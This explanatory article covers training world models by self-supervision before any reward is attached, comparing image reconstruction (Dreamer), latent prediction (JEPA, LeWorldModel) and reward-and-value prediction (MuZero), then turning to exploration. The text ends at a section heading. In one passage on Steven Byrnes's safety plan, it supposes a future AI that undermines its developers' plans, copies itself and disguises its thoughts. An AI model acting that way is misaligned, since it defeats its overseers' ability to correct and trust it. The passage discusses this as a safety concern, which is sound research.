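# Learning a world model by self-supervision before attaching reward

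## What learning a world model before reward means

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, usually given the agent's action. Reward is a number that scores what happens to the agent, and engineers design the agent's learning or planning to increase it. Many agents learn about the world and about reward at the same time, from the same experience. Alternatively, an agent can first learn to predict, without labels or reward, and receive a goal only afterwards. Language models already go through roughly this sequence. It is less clear whether agents that act in a physical or simulated world can do the same, partly because "before reward" can mean several different things.

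### The parts of a learning agent

Suppose a robot has to clear a kitchen table. At each moment it receives an observation (a camera image and its joint angles) and outputs an action (a set of motor commands). The reward might be +1 when a plate lands in the dishwasher rack, −5 when a plate breaks, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action.

Reward alone is a poor guide from one moment to the next, since the robot gets 0 both while it carries a plate towards the rack and while it faces the wall. Most agents therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a state. The usual way to make "total future reward" exact is to discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

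Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The value of a state is the average Gₜ the robot can expect if it keeps following its current policy. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the robot a slight reason to reach it sooner.

A value function is only useful for the reward it was learned from. If the owner decides that the robot should lay the table instead of clearing it, the old values will mislead it. The robot's world model holds knowledge that stays true when the goal changes, such as that plates fall when the gripper opens and break on tiles. The world model is learned first in the hope that it will be useful for whatever goal comes later.

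To predict well, the robot needs more than its latest camera image. A cup hidden behind the cereal box is still there, and the same view of a cupboard door might come from either end of the kitchen. So the robot predicts from a compressed internal description of its situation, called the latent state, which it builds up from what it has seen and done so far. The robot can also use the world model to plan. It runs several candidate sequences of actions through the model, adds up the reward it expects from each, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again from the new observation. Control engineers have worked with predictive models in this way since the 1950s, but learning the model from data is newer.

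Self-supervised learning is one way to learn a world model before reward. For example, a network can predict the hidden last second of a one-minute video from a kitchen, using the rest of the video and the motor commands. Training adjusts the network to reduce the prediction error. The recording contains the right answer, so training needs no human labeling and no reward.

Reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour to obtain more reward. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns the best actions directly from interaction, without a world model. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses a world model to plan or practise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which feedback from the environment improves the policy and the model together. A reward-free stage would instead train the model first, before reward is used to improve the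 policy.

### The precedent of language models

A language model starts with pretraining. The network receives a very large body of text and learns to predict each next word or fragment of a word from the ones before it. This is self-supervised learning, and no reward tells the network which continuations anyone would like. Post-training comes afterwards: developers collect human judgements of the model's answers, or set it problems whose answers a program can check, turn the results into a reward, and apply reinforcement learning. Between the two stages there is a file of weights that no reward has yet altered. Developers can copy it, test it, and post-train it in several different ways. (The precedent is imperfect, since predicting human text already yields a kind of behaviour, and predicting camera images does not.)

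An agent that learns continually from its own rewarded activity has no such file. Suppose the kitchen robot begins with random weights and learns on the job. On Monday it breaks a plate and receives a reward of −5. Its policy shifts, so on Tuesday it avoids plates and handles spoons. The world model then learns from Tuesday's recordings, which are mostly of spoons. Reward therefore affects the world model through the robot's behaviour, even if the model's training rule doesn't use reward. The only version of the robot unaffected by reward is the one from Monday morning, which can't predict anything. An animal is in much the same position from birth.

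### Separate losses, separate stages, separate data

The Monday-and-Tuesday robot shows that asking whether an agent learned its world model "without reward" is too coarse. The question combines at least three properties that we might want to distinguish, and an agent can have any one of them without the other two.

Begin with the losses. A loss is the quantity that training pushes down, and the losses are separate when errors about reward adjust the policy and the value function but leave the world model alone. This is easy to get wrong because of how people use the term. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey, note that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often define a world model as a transition function plus a reward predictor. The survey's own general formula also has reward in it:

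p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

A world model can be defined as the probability of the next latent state s, the next observation o and the reward r, given the present latent state and the action a. This definition includes reward, so "world model first, reward later" is close to a contradiction. Separating the two requires a narrower definition, in which a world model predicts only what the agent will observe.

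A programmer can attach a reward predictor without harming the world model by letting the predictor read the latent state but blocking its errors from flowing back into the model. If the errors do flow back, training pushes the latent state to hold whatever helps predict reward. A robot that earns reward only for plates may then end up with a latent state that holds a lot of information about plates and little about anything else.

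The kitchen robot can have separate losses for its world model and its reward without any other separation between the two. If its programmer blocks the reward errors completely, only prediction error adjusts the world model. But the robot still learns both in the same week, and what it records still depends on its learned avoidance of breakages.

Training a world model in a separate stage before the policy does not by itself keep reward from influencing the model. Suppose a firm has years of logs from an old warehouse cart, which it trained to earn a reward for each delivery. The firm trains a world model for a new cart on these logs, then freezes the model before the new cart starts to learn a policy. Reward still shapes the latent state if the firm lets errors in predicting the logged rewards train it, as this firm does. Reward also affects what the model can learn about the building,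 because the old cart was trained to make deliveries and its logs cover hardly anything beyond the delivery routes.

Data is separate when it was collected without pursuing reward. For example, a robot arm in a greenhouse might move at random among the tomato plants while a sensor records +1 whenever a ripe tomato drops into the basket. A single network learns from the recordings to predict the next image, predict the reward and propose movements at the same time, and errors on all three tasks adjust its shared latent state. The arm does not carry out the proposed movements until the experiment is over, so reward shapes the model from the first update without influencing what the arm experiences.

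Language-model pretraining comes before reward in every sense. Its loss is prediction error, it happens first, and the network did not collect its training text by pursuing a reward, although the people who wrote the text had aims of their own. This may be why discussions of the idea tend to conflate these senses. An agent's training can fit one sense without fitting the others, and which one matters depends on the worry. Someone who wants a model that can serve many goals should care about the losses and the data, because a gap in either leaves the model ignorant of things that did not earn reward. Someone who wants to inspect a system before it has any goals mainly needs a separate stage, which must be both early and free of reward, as the warehouse cart's was not.

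### Where the idea comes from

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, suggested learning a world model before attaching reward because he wanted machines to learn faster. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) noted that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement-learning trials to discover that it should slow down for a bend. On his account, the adolescent already has a model of how the physical world behaves, much of it acquired by watching as an infant. Trials in the real world are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so a machine should also learn as much as it can before it acts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) says the predictive model at the centre of the design should learn "largely by passive observation, and less often by interaction".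 The agent's goals come from a separate, hard-wired cost, which it can compute for imagined futures without acting them out. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) points out that this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning.

LeCun also argues that a reward, being a single number, teaches the agent very little per trial, whereas every frame of video offers a great deal to predict. He contrasts training the world model "from taking actions and getting rewards" with training it to predict the state of the world. In the second case, the system learns most of its parameters through prediction, and reward plays a fairly minor part. This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it concerns only the proportion learned from each source. It supports using separate losses and preferring data from observation, and it would still hold if the stages were mixed a good deal.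 LeCun describes the work as a position paper that offers a vision for assembling mostly existing ideas, and he leaves open how much a machine can learn by watching and how much it can learn only by acting.

Steven Byrnes arrived at the same ordering through work on AI safety. He studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI whose learning algorithms resemble those a human brain uses during its lifetime. He classes these algorithms as a form of model-based reinforcement learning. In 2023, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, he sketched what he would try if someone published such an algorithm tomorrow. He would let the AI learn a concept such as "human flourishing" and then edit its values so that it treats this concept as very good.

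The edit has to come after the AI understands the concept but before it is both willing and able to undermine its developers' plans, make backup copies of itself or disguise its thoughts. Byrnes hopes there is a gap between these two points. He mentions two things that could help developers make the edit in that gap: confining the AI, and "(maybe)" running the first stage of training in "passive (pure self-supervised) learning mode".

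Byrnes makes this suggestion in half a sentence, in an answer that begins "I dunno", and doesn't explain his reasoning, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a worked-out proposal. Presumably, a system that only predicts has no goals yet for the developers to threaten, so it can learn a great deal before it has a motive to resist. On this reasoning, the separate stage provides most of the benefit, whereas for LeCun it was nearly optional.

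### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes's remark relies on a picture of the brain that he sets out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. He assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, to a Learning Subsystem, which starts out producing more or less random outputs and becomes useful only through learning within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Evolution built its circuits in advance, and among other things they send the reward signals that the Learning Subsystem learns from. In his deliberately oversimplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn and a human's rewards high social status, so two broadly similar learning algorithms end up doing very different things.

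In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, from 2026, Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, as would people who think evolution has in effect pretrained it. He thinks that without the Steering Subsystem, the cortex could do nothing except build a world model by predicting its sensory inputs. He compares this to MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to their rules, and says that MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its reward were fixed at zero.

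The Learning Subsystem does reinforcement learning as well as prediction, and in a living animal the reward signals arrive from the start. So although a cortex without reward would be left only with prediction, the border between Byrnes's two subsystems is not the border between prediction and reward. Byrnes also expects that a brain-like AGI will need an innate drive for curiosity early in training, though developers could probably switch it off later. Such a drive is itself a reward, so if he is right, his passive first stage would either leave the AI short of knowledge or involve some reward.

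A brain-like AGI would have what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot" in its source code, where programmers could put any reward function they liked. A reward-free stage amounts to leaving that slot empty for a while. Can engineers build a capable agent this way, keeping losses, stages and data separate, or at least enough of them to justify the effort? And would they stay separate if the agent learns as a cortex does?

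## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

An engineer who wants to train a world model before there is any reward has to decide what the model should predict. Most of the thousands of pixels in a camera image will never matter for any goal, which is a drawback of the obvious choice, predicting the next image. Researchers have mainly trained models to predict the whole image, a learned summary of it, or only the rewards and values that a planner needs. Predicting only rewards and values means giving up the reward-free stage, but the argument for it is strong enough that anyone who wants to keep that stage should have an answer to it.

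A simple video game helps to compare these objectives. A white 4-pixel ball bounces around a 64-by-64-pixel screen. The agent slides a paddle just below the visible picture, earning +1 for each ball it returns and −1 for each miss. Behind the ball, a tree's shimmering leaves cover a quarter of the screen. Of the things on screen, only the ball affects the score, but a model that leaves it out gets only 4 of 4,096 pixels wrong, or about 0.1%.

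### Predicting the image

The Dreamer agents learn a world model and train their policy on sequences that the model generates. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

For each new image oₜ, an encoder produces a short code zₜ, with the help of a running summary hₜ of earlier codes and actions. A dynamics predictor guesses the same code from hₜ alone, without the image. A decoder then redraws the image from hₜ and zₜ, which together make up the latent state. Two small networks also read the latent state and predict the reward rₜ and whether the episode continues, cₜ. The loss for all of this is:

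total loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

prediction loss = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

The prediction loss sums three terms, which measure how poorly the latent state predicts the image, the reward and the end of the episode. Each term, −ln p, shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to what actually happened. A standard Dreamer agent includes the reward term from the start, so its losses are not separated in the way a reward-free stage needs. An engineer could delete the reward term, or stop its gradients from reaching the rest of the model, and keep everything else.

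The dynamics and representation losses compare the encoder's code (q) with the guess made without the image (p). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Both formulas contain the same divergence but put sg, short for stop-gradient, in different places to mark the part that training must leave unchanged. The dynamics loss therefore improves the guess, while the representation loss makes the code easier to guess. Dreamer gives the representation loss a small weight. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) explains that a similar imbalance in DreamerV2 is meant to avoid pulling the code towards a predictor that has not yet learned much.

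If the loss had only these two divergences, an encoder could minimize it by giving every image the same code, because that code is trivial to predict. The decoder prevents this, since it can't reconstruct different images from one code. The max(1, …) also helps by switching off each divergence once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so training concentrates on the prediction loss.

DreamerV2's decoder treats pixel errors as Gaussian, so its image loss is half the sum of the squared brightness errors over all pixels, plus a constant. With white as 1 and black as 0, a model that leaves out the ball gets 4 pixels wrong by 1 each, for a total squared error of 4. If the leaves vary by about 0.1 around their average brightness, a model that paints all 1,024 leaf pixels with that average has a total squared error of 1,024 × 0.01, or about 10. If the latent state has room for only the ball or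 the leaves, training will favor the leaves because encoding them lowers the image loss more.

The representation loss instead favours encoding the ball, because a ball in steady flight is easier to predict than the leaves. What the model encodes depends on the balance between these terms. Hafner and colleagues say that complex scenes need a stronger push towards predictable codes, while simple graphics in which single pixels matter need a weaker one. They report that DreamerV3's settings work for both.

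The earlier version, DreamerV2, matched or beat its model-free rivals on most Atari games, but not on Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel, so the reconstruction loss does little to make the model represent it.

An agent can still do well despite this problem. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier preprint on DreamerV3, report a Video Pinball score of 940,631, ahead of MuZero's 775,304. In Breakout, another ball game, DreamerV3 scored 384 and MuZero 799. Both agents had a budget of 200 million steps. With only about two hours of play to learn from, DreamerV3 scored 10 in Breakout, where random play scores 2, and −4 in Pong, where a human scores 15. Image prediction alone doesn't explain these low scores, because IRIS, another agent whose world model generates images,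 scored 84 in Breakout and 15 in Pong with the same amount of play.

### Predicting a summary of the image

LeCun's preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts the encoding of missing or future input instead of redrawing the image. *QQWorld* (2026) gives the usual motivation: pixel prediction provides rich supervision, but it slows planning and makes the model represent low-level details that may be irrelevant to control.

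Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a small JEPA on recorded images and actions, with no rewards. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the present one and the action:

zₜ = enc(oₜ),  ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

prediction loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The difficulty is that the same network produces both the prediction's input and its target. Suppose the encoder outputs (0, 0, …, 0) for every image and the predictor also always outputs zeros. The difference between prediction and target is then zero at every step, so the loss is as low as possible even though the latent state contains no information. Researchers call this failure representation collapse.

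One remedy is to compute the target with a second copy of the encoder that isn't trained on the prediction error. Its weights θ′ slowly follow the main encoder's weights θ, for instance by the rule θ′ ← 0.99θ′ + 0.01θ. I-JEPA for images and V-JEPA for video both do this. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, so the method works only if training doesn't reach that solution. Maes and colleagues note that the theory of why it works is limited, since the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective. A simpler option is to use a frozen pretrained encoder. DINO-WM, for example, predicts the features of DINOv2, an image model trained on more than 100 million images. A frozen encoder can't collapse, but the world model is limited to the information that encoder preserves.

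Other remedies add a penalty that a collapsed encoder cannot avoid. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025), in *Simple, Good, Fast*, use two terms from an image-learning method called VICReg. For each number zⱼ in the vector, measured over a batch of images, the penalties are:

variance term = max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + 0.0001))

covariance term = the sum of Cov(zⱼ, zₖ)² over all k ≠ j

A constant encoder has zero variance and incurs a penalty of 0.99 on every number in the vector. The encoder could still satisfy the variance term by copying one fact, such as the ball's horizontal position, into every number, so the covariance term penalises numbers that vary together. But the terms need balancing. PLDM, a JEPA world model built on this approach, has seven terms in its loss, and several of them were noisy during training when Maes and colleagues ran it.

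*LeJEPA* (2025) replaces these terms with a single requirement that the vectors, taken over many images, should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly is hard in a space of many dimensions. The regulariser, called SIGReg, instead picks M random directions uₘ, projects all the vectors onto each one, and measures how far the resulting list of single numbers is from a standard bell curve:

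SIGReg(Z) = (1/M) Σₘ T(Zuₘ)

Here Z is the batch of vectors and T is a standard statistic for testing whether numbers follow a bell curve. The Cramér–Wold theorem guarantees that if the projections match in all directions, the whole distribution matches. A collapsed encoder fails the test in every direction because its projections all have the same value. LeWorldModel's complete loss is the prediction loss plus 0.1 × SIGReg, with SIGReg computed over 1,024 directions.

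According to *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), the LeJEPA work identifies the Gaussian as the distribution that minimises the risk of error on later prediction tasks. This suits a model trained before anyone has chosen its task. In *LeJEPA*'s image experiments, simple classifiers using the learned features reached 77.1% and 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method also transferred to other tasks better than a version of I-JEPA with a larger network and a longer training schedule.

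LeWorldModel gives some evidence that the same idea works for agents. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's at Push-T, a task of pushing a block into position, but DINO-WM was slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube in three dimensions. Maes and colleagues also trained small networks to read physical quantities from each model's latent state. A linear readout of the Push-T block's angle had a correlation with the true angle of 0.902 for LeWorldModel, 0.745 for PLDM and 0.979 for DINO-WM. When they decoded LeWorldModel's imagined sequences into images, the layout of the scene was right, but some fine details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper, were wrong.

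In a JEPA, the ball's size does not enter the loss directly, though an encoder may still struggle to find a tiny ball. The ball's position varies and is predictable, so encoding it helps the embeddings match the Gaussian and adds little prediction error. The exact pattern of leaves also varies, but the model can't predict it, so encoding it raises the prediction loss. This looks like an advantage over image prediction.

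But the JEPA favours the ball only because it is predictable. If the leaves were replaced by a drifting cloud, or by wallpaper that changed between recordings but not within them, the loss would give no reason to prefer the ball, because either would be at least as predictable. Nothing in a reward-free loss refers to a task, so *Sub-JEPA* (2026), which applies the Gaussian regulariser within several random subspaces, seems too generous in crediting latent prediction with concentrating capacity on "task-relevant structure". *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) more carefully describes SIGReg's latent states as making "no commitment about which directions of variation matter".

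The regulariser can even hurt performance when there is little to represent. LeWorldModel did worse than both rival methods on Two-Room, the simplest task Maes and colleagues tried, in which an agent moves between two rooms. They suggest that representations of a world with so few independent quantities can't easily fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. The ball game without its tree would have the same problem, because the ball's position and velocity are only four numbers.

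It is also unclear how much a Gaussian latent state guarantees. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) cites a proof by Klindt and colleagues that accurate prediction combined with Gaussian regularisation recovers the world's underlying quantities, up to a linear map. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that SIGReg constrains only the overall distribution, so it does not ensure that different observations receive different vectors. These claims are compatible, since the proof needs accurate prediction as well as the regulariser. But trained models predict imperfectly, so an engineer can't assume from a Gaussian distribution alone that the latent state encodes a particular object, such as a ball.

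### Predicting only reward and value

MuZero does not try to predict observations at all. It encodes an observation into a latent state, runs that state forward through a series of actions, and predicts the reward and value at each step. Leaving aside a further term for the choice of action, its loss is roughly:

loss = Σₖ [error in the predicted reward at step t + k + error in the predicted value at step t + k]

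Zidan and colleagues describe this as an implicit model that predicts only what planning requires. Its latent state doesn't have to resemble the screen, as long as its predictions are accurate.

Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach a theory. It rests on the Bellman update, the basic step by which an agent computes values. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state. The update replaces v(s) with:

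(Tπ v)(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γv(s′)

The average is over the actions a that π might take in state s and the states s′ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. If the functions in the set depend on the ball and the paddle but not on the leaves, a model of the game without the tree is value equivalent to the real game.

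The case for training a model this way starts with limited capacity. Every network has a limit, and a model that has to account for the whole image uses much of its capacity on things the planner will never need. In the ball game, a model that ignores the ball can't distinguish a return from a miss. If the two are equally common, its best prediction is a reward of 0, which is wrong by 1 every time. The ball takes up a thousandth of the screen, but ignoring it causes essentially all of the error in reward, so a model trained on reward quickly learns to include the ball in its latent state. The leaves never change the reward or the value, so the model has no incentive to include them. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent may therefore find a simpler model without losing performance, and that this principle underlies the success of MuZero and several earlier systems. *Proper Value Equivalence*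 (2021) makes the same criticism of classical model learning, which ignores how the model will be used. This is a problem for reward-free training that more computing power only partly solves. A more accurate model also isn't always more useful, which matters again once an agent acts on its model.

The argument depends on knowing which policies and functions matter. Each function added to the set is another condition for the model to meet, so the set of acceptable models can shrink but never grow. Suppose the game has finitely many states and the sets contain every policy and every function. Setting v to zero everywhere leaves only r(s, a), so the model must get every reward right. Now let v be 1 in one state and 0 in all the others. The update then equals the reward plus γ times the probability of reaching that state, so the model must get that probability right too. Repeating this for each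 state shows that a model that is value equivalent for every possible goal must be a complete model of the world, including the leaves.

So value equivalence saves capacity only when the goal is known in advance. It can suit an engineer who is building an agent to play one game. It is much less useful when the model has to serve goals nobody has chosen yet, because the next goal may depend on information the model has discarded. If the owner of the ball game later offered a reward for noticing when the wind picks up, an agent trained on returns and misses would have to learn about leaves from scratch.

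MuZero's objective can't train a useful encoder during a reward-free stage. If every reward is zero, every value is zero too, so the model can reach zero error by encoding every input identically and predicting zero, which is representation collapse again. MuZero normally avoids collapse only because rewards differ between situations, whereas an image predictor avoids it by having to reconstruct the pixels, and a JEPA by using a regulariser or target encoder.

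### Blocking one source of error at a time

Dreamer normally learns its latent state from images and rewards together. Hafner and colleagues tested how much each contributes by training two altered versions of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. In one version, errors in predicting reward and value did not adjust the latent state, although the networks that make those predictions still took it as input and learned from it. In the other, errors in reconstructing the image did not adjust the latent state. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on the reconstruction errors. Their curves for individual tasks show that the reward and value errors improve performance somewhat further.

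The DreamerV2 paper reports results from a similar experiment on 55 Atari games. It scores each game as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1, and averages over the games.

| Version of DreamerV2 | Average score | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | – |
| Reward errors blocked | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Image errors blocked | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

Blocking the reward errors made hardly any difference by this measure, and it helped in 15 games. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a latent state not specifically trained to predict past rewards may generalise better to new situations. Relative to a human gamer, the median score rose slightly, from 1.64 to 1.68, but the mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18. Hafner and colleagues warn that a few games, such as Crazy Climber and Video Pinball, dominate this mean because the human gamer did badly at them, so the capped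 score is probably the better guide. Still, reward errors seem to have helped considerably in some games.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn nearly everything in its latent state from images and still learn to play well. Hafner and colleagues say the finding could allow future agents to pretrain on data without rewards, which their group later did with Dreamer 4. But the experiment separated only the losses. Like the kitchen robot, the agent with blocked reward errors still gathered its experience while pursuing reward.

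The experiment also does not refute value equivalence. Blocking the image errors removed most of the training signal from Dreamer, which was designed to learn from images. MuZero was designed to learn from reward and value, and it does so successfully. After 200 million steps on Atari, its median score was 693% of the human gamer's, while DreamerV3's was 830%. Learning this way does seem to take a lot of computation. According to the DreamerV2 paper, training one MuZero agent on Atari takes 80 accelerator days, compared with 10 for DreamerV2, though MuZero's tree search accounts for some of that time.

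A model labelled self-supervised may also learn from reward, which is easy to overlook. *Simple, Good, Fast* trains its world model without reconstruction, using a JEPA-like prediction loss with variance and covariance terms. Stop-gradients prevent errors in a separate transition model from affecting the encoder. The reward loss, as written, has no stop-gradient, so errors in predicting reward also shape the latent state. Reusing this design for a reward-free stage would require removing the reward gradient to the encoder.

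### When most of the picture is irrelevant

Image prediction suits Atari because many of the games have still backgrounds and much of what moves on the screen affects the score. A camera in a real kitchen or on a street records far more detail that is irrelevant to the task. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that Dreamer's decoder forces all the information in the observation through the latent state, which would include this irrelevant detail. Like *DreamingV2* (2022), it keeps much of Dreamer's design but drops the decoder.

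The evidence on whether visual clutter harms agents that reconstruct images is mixed. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomised levels and visual distractions, DreamerV3 had a normalised average score of 66.0, about the same as the 64.9 of PPG, a tuned model-free agent. It scored far below PPG in some games (8.6 against 31.3 in Bigfish) and well above it in others (23.8 against 13.4 in Plunder). So these distractions don't ruin an agent that reconstructs images. However, Hafner and colleagues ran each game only once, and DreamerV3's model was also trained to predict reward, which could have helped it learn which parts of the image mattered. A model trained without reward would not have that help.

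Results from robotics are clearer evidence against reconstruction. In the simulated manipulation tasks of *FOCUS*, the robot, the table and the background take up most of the image, and the object the robot has to handle is small. Dreamer's decoder reconstructed a can and a banana as cloudy shapes, which *FOCUS* attributes to the lack of a significant error signal. The paper's own model, which represents objects explicitly, reconstructed them accurately. This is the ball problem in a more realistic setting, and Dreamer's latent state may have lost the information about the object that the robot needs.

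JEPA models have had less testing of this kind. Maes and colleagues measured how much LeWorldModel's prediction error rose when something impossible happened in a recording. When an object jumped to a random place, the error rose sharply in all three environments. When an object abruptly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This pattern is encouraging for moving things around, where position usually matters more than colour, but it would be a problem for a robot that has to sort red blocks from blue ones. The results also don't show how the model would cope with a busy background. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* reports that, in randomised environments, action-conditioned JEPAs need regularisation beyond the VICReg or SIGReg terms.

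Designers can tell a model something about what matters without giving it a reward. The *FOCUS* model singles out objects. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* takes LeWorldModel from simulation to recordings from a real outdoor robot, and uses depth information during training to steer the latent state towards physical structure. Both methods rely on a human judgement about what is likely to be useful, but one broad enough that it could serve many goals. For example, a robot needs to locate the plates whether it is clearing the table or laying it.

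A reward-free stage can therefore train the model to predict either images or encodings, perhaps with a hint of this kind. Reconstruction seems safer when the background changes little and a small detail might turn out to matter. A JEPA looks more promising when much of the scene is unpredictable clutter, although there are still too few direct comparisons to settle this. Either way, the model can only learn about what its recordings contain. Maes and colleagues list their method's dependence on recordings with sufficient coverage as a limitation, and an agent without a reward has no obvious reason to collect such recordings.

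## Gathering experience before there is a reward

A task reward draws an agent towards the situations that matter for its task. Without one, an engineer has to decide whose actions the model will learn from and how those actions are chosen. The kitchen robot could watch recordings of people, move at random, or follow an incentive to explore. Incentives to explore, which are themselves rewards, have done best on most tests so far.

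### Watching others act

Video is the easiest experience to obtain, since people have already uploaded more footage of kitchens than a robot could collect in years. But a model trained only on video learns p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ), the probability of the next observation given the earlier ones, while a planner needs p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ), which also conditions on the robot's own action aₜ.

Suppose that in nearly every clip of someone carrying a wet glass, the glass ends up on a rack. The model will predict that wet glasses end up on racks. It can't predict what would happen if the robot opened its gripper halfway there, because the people in the clips held on and the clips contain no gripper commands. (An old experiment on kittens suggests that animals also learn less from movement they don't produce themselves.)

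One solution is to train on video first and then on a small set of recordings that include the robot's commands. The model has already learned from the video how glasses move, so it mainly uses the labelled recordings to learn which commands produce which movements. Zidan and colleagues count V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, among the systems in which large-scale self-supervised pretraining supports robot planning. Both V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 train on a lot of video and much less action-labelled data.

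An engineer can also infer the missing actions. A network learns from the labelled recordings to predict which command came between two successive frames, and its predictions are then used to label the rest of the video. Without labels, one network can compress the change between two frames into one of, say, eight codes, while a second network learns to predict the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. With so few codes, each tends to stand for a common change, such as a hand moving left. A few labelled examples then show which command matches which code. If something else in the picture moves, such as a cat, a code may represent that movement instead. Inferring actions also cannot add events that nobody filmed, such as this particular gripper slipping on wet glass.

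Demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot's arm, record the actions but contain few mistakes. *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot also benefits from practising on its own. The robot learned from a small set of demonstrations and a million steps of its own practice in a simulator, and was then fine-tuned on a few demonstrations from a changed version of the simulator. It succeeded 73.9% of the time on average over seven manipulation tasks, compared with 40.1% for a robot that imitated the same demonstrations without practising.

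Three other methods that also practised in the simulator averaged between 18.5% and 39.4%, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues call the practice reward-free because the simulator supplied no reward. But their system learned its own reward, which the robot pursued while its model learned. This reward was higher for behaviour that resembled the demonstrations and for behaviour the robot had not often tried.

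### Acting at random

The simplest way for an agent to produce its own data is to choose actions at random, as the greenhouse arm did. Random action favours no goal, but it rarely gets through a long sequence of steps. Suppose the robot must make 20 two-way choices to open a locked cupboard, and only one sequence works. Random action would succeed on average once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. At two minutes per attempt, the robot would need about four years of continuous work to open the cupboard once, and until then its model would have no data about the contents.

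In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) note that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a far corner of an environment, and that most standard algorithms in practical use still explore with simple randomness or a variant of it.

### Rewarding prediction error

A less wasteful agent would go where its model still has something to learn. An early way to arrange this was to use the model's prediction error as a reward:

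rₜ = ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖²

Here ô is the observation the model predicted and o is the actual observation. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy to obtain more of this reward, while the model trains on the observations the policy collects. After the robot has opened one drawer a few dozen times, the model predicts its contents well, so the reward there falls towards zero and the policy shifts to another drawer.

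Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails if part of the world is unpredictable. The test world in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) is a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell displays 200 pixels, each either 0 or 1. Half the cells always display the same pattern, so a model can learn them perfectly. The other half display fresh random pixels on every visit. The best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the error over a cell's 200 pixels stays at about √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07 however long the model trains. An agent that maximises prediction error will end up in the random half and stay there.

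Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stops exploring to watch a screen of static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world. Prediction error includes both, but only the epistemic part indicates that there is something to learn.

### Rewarding disagreement

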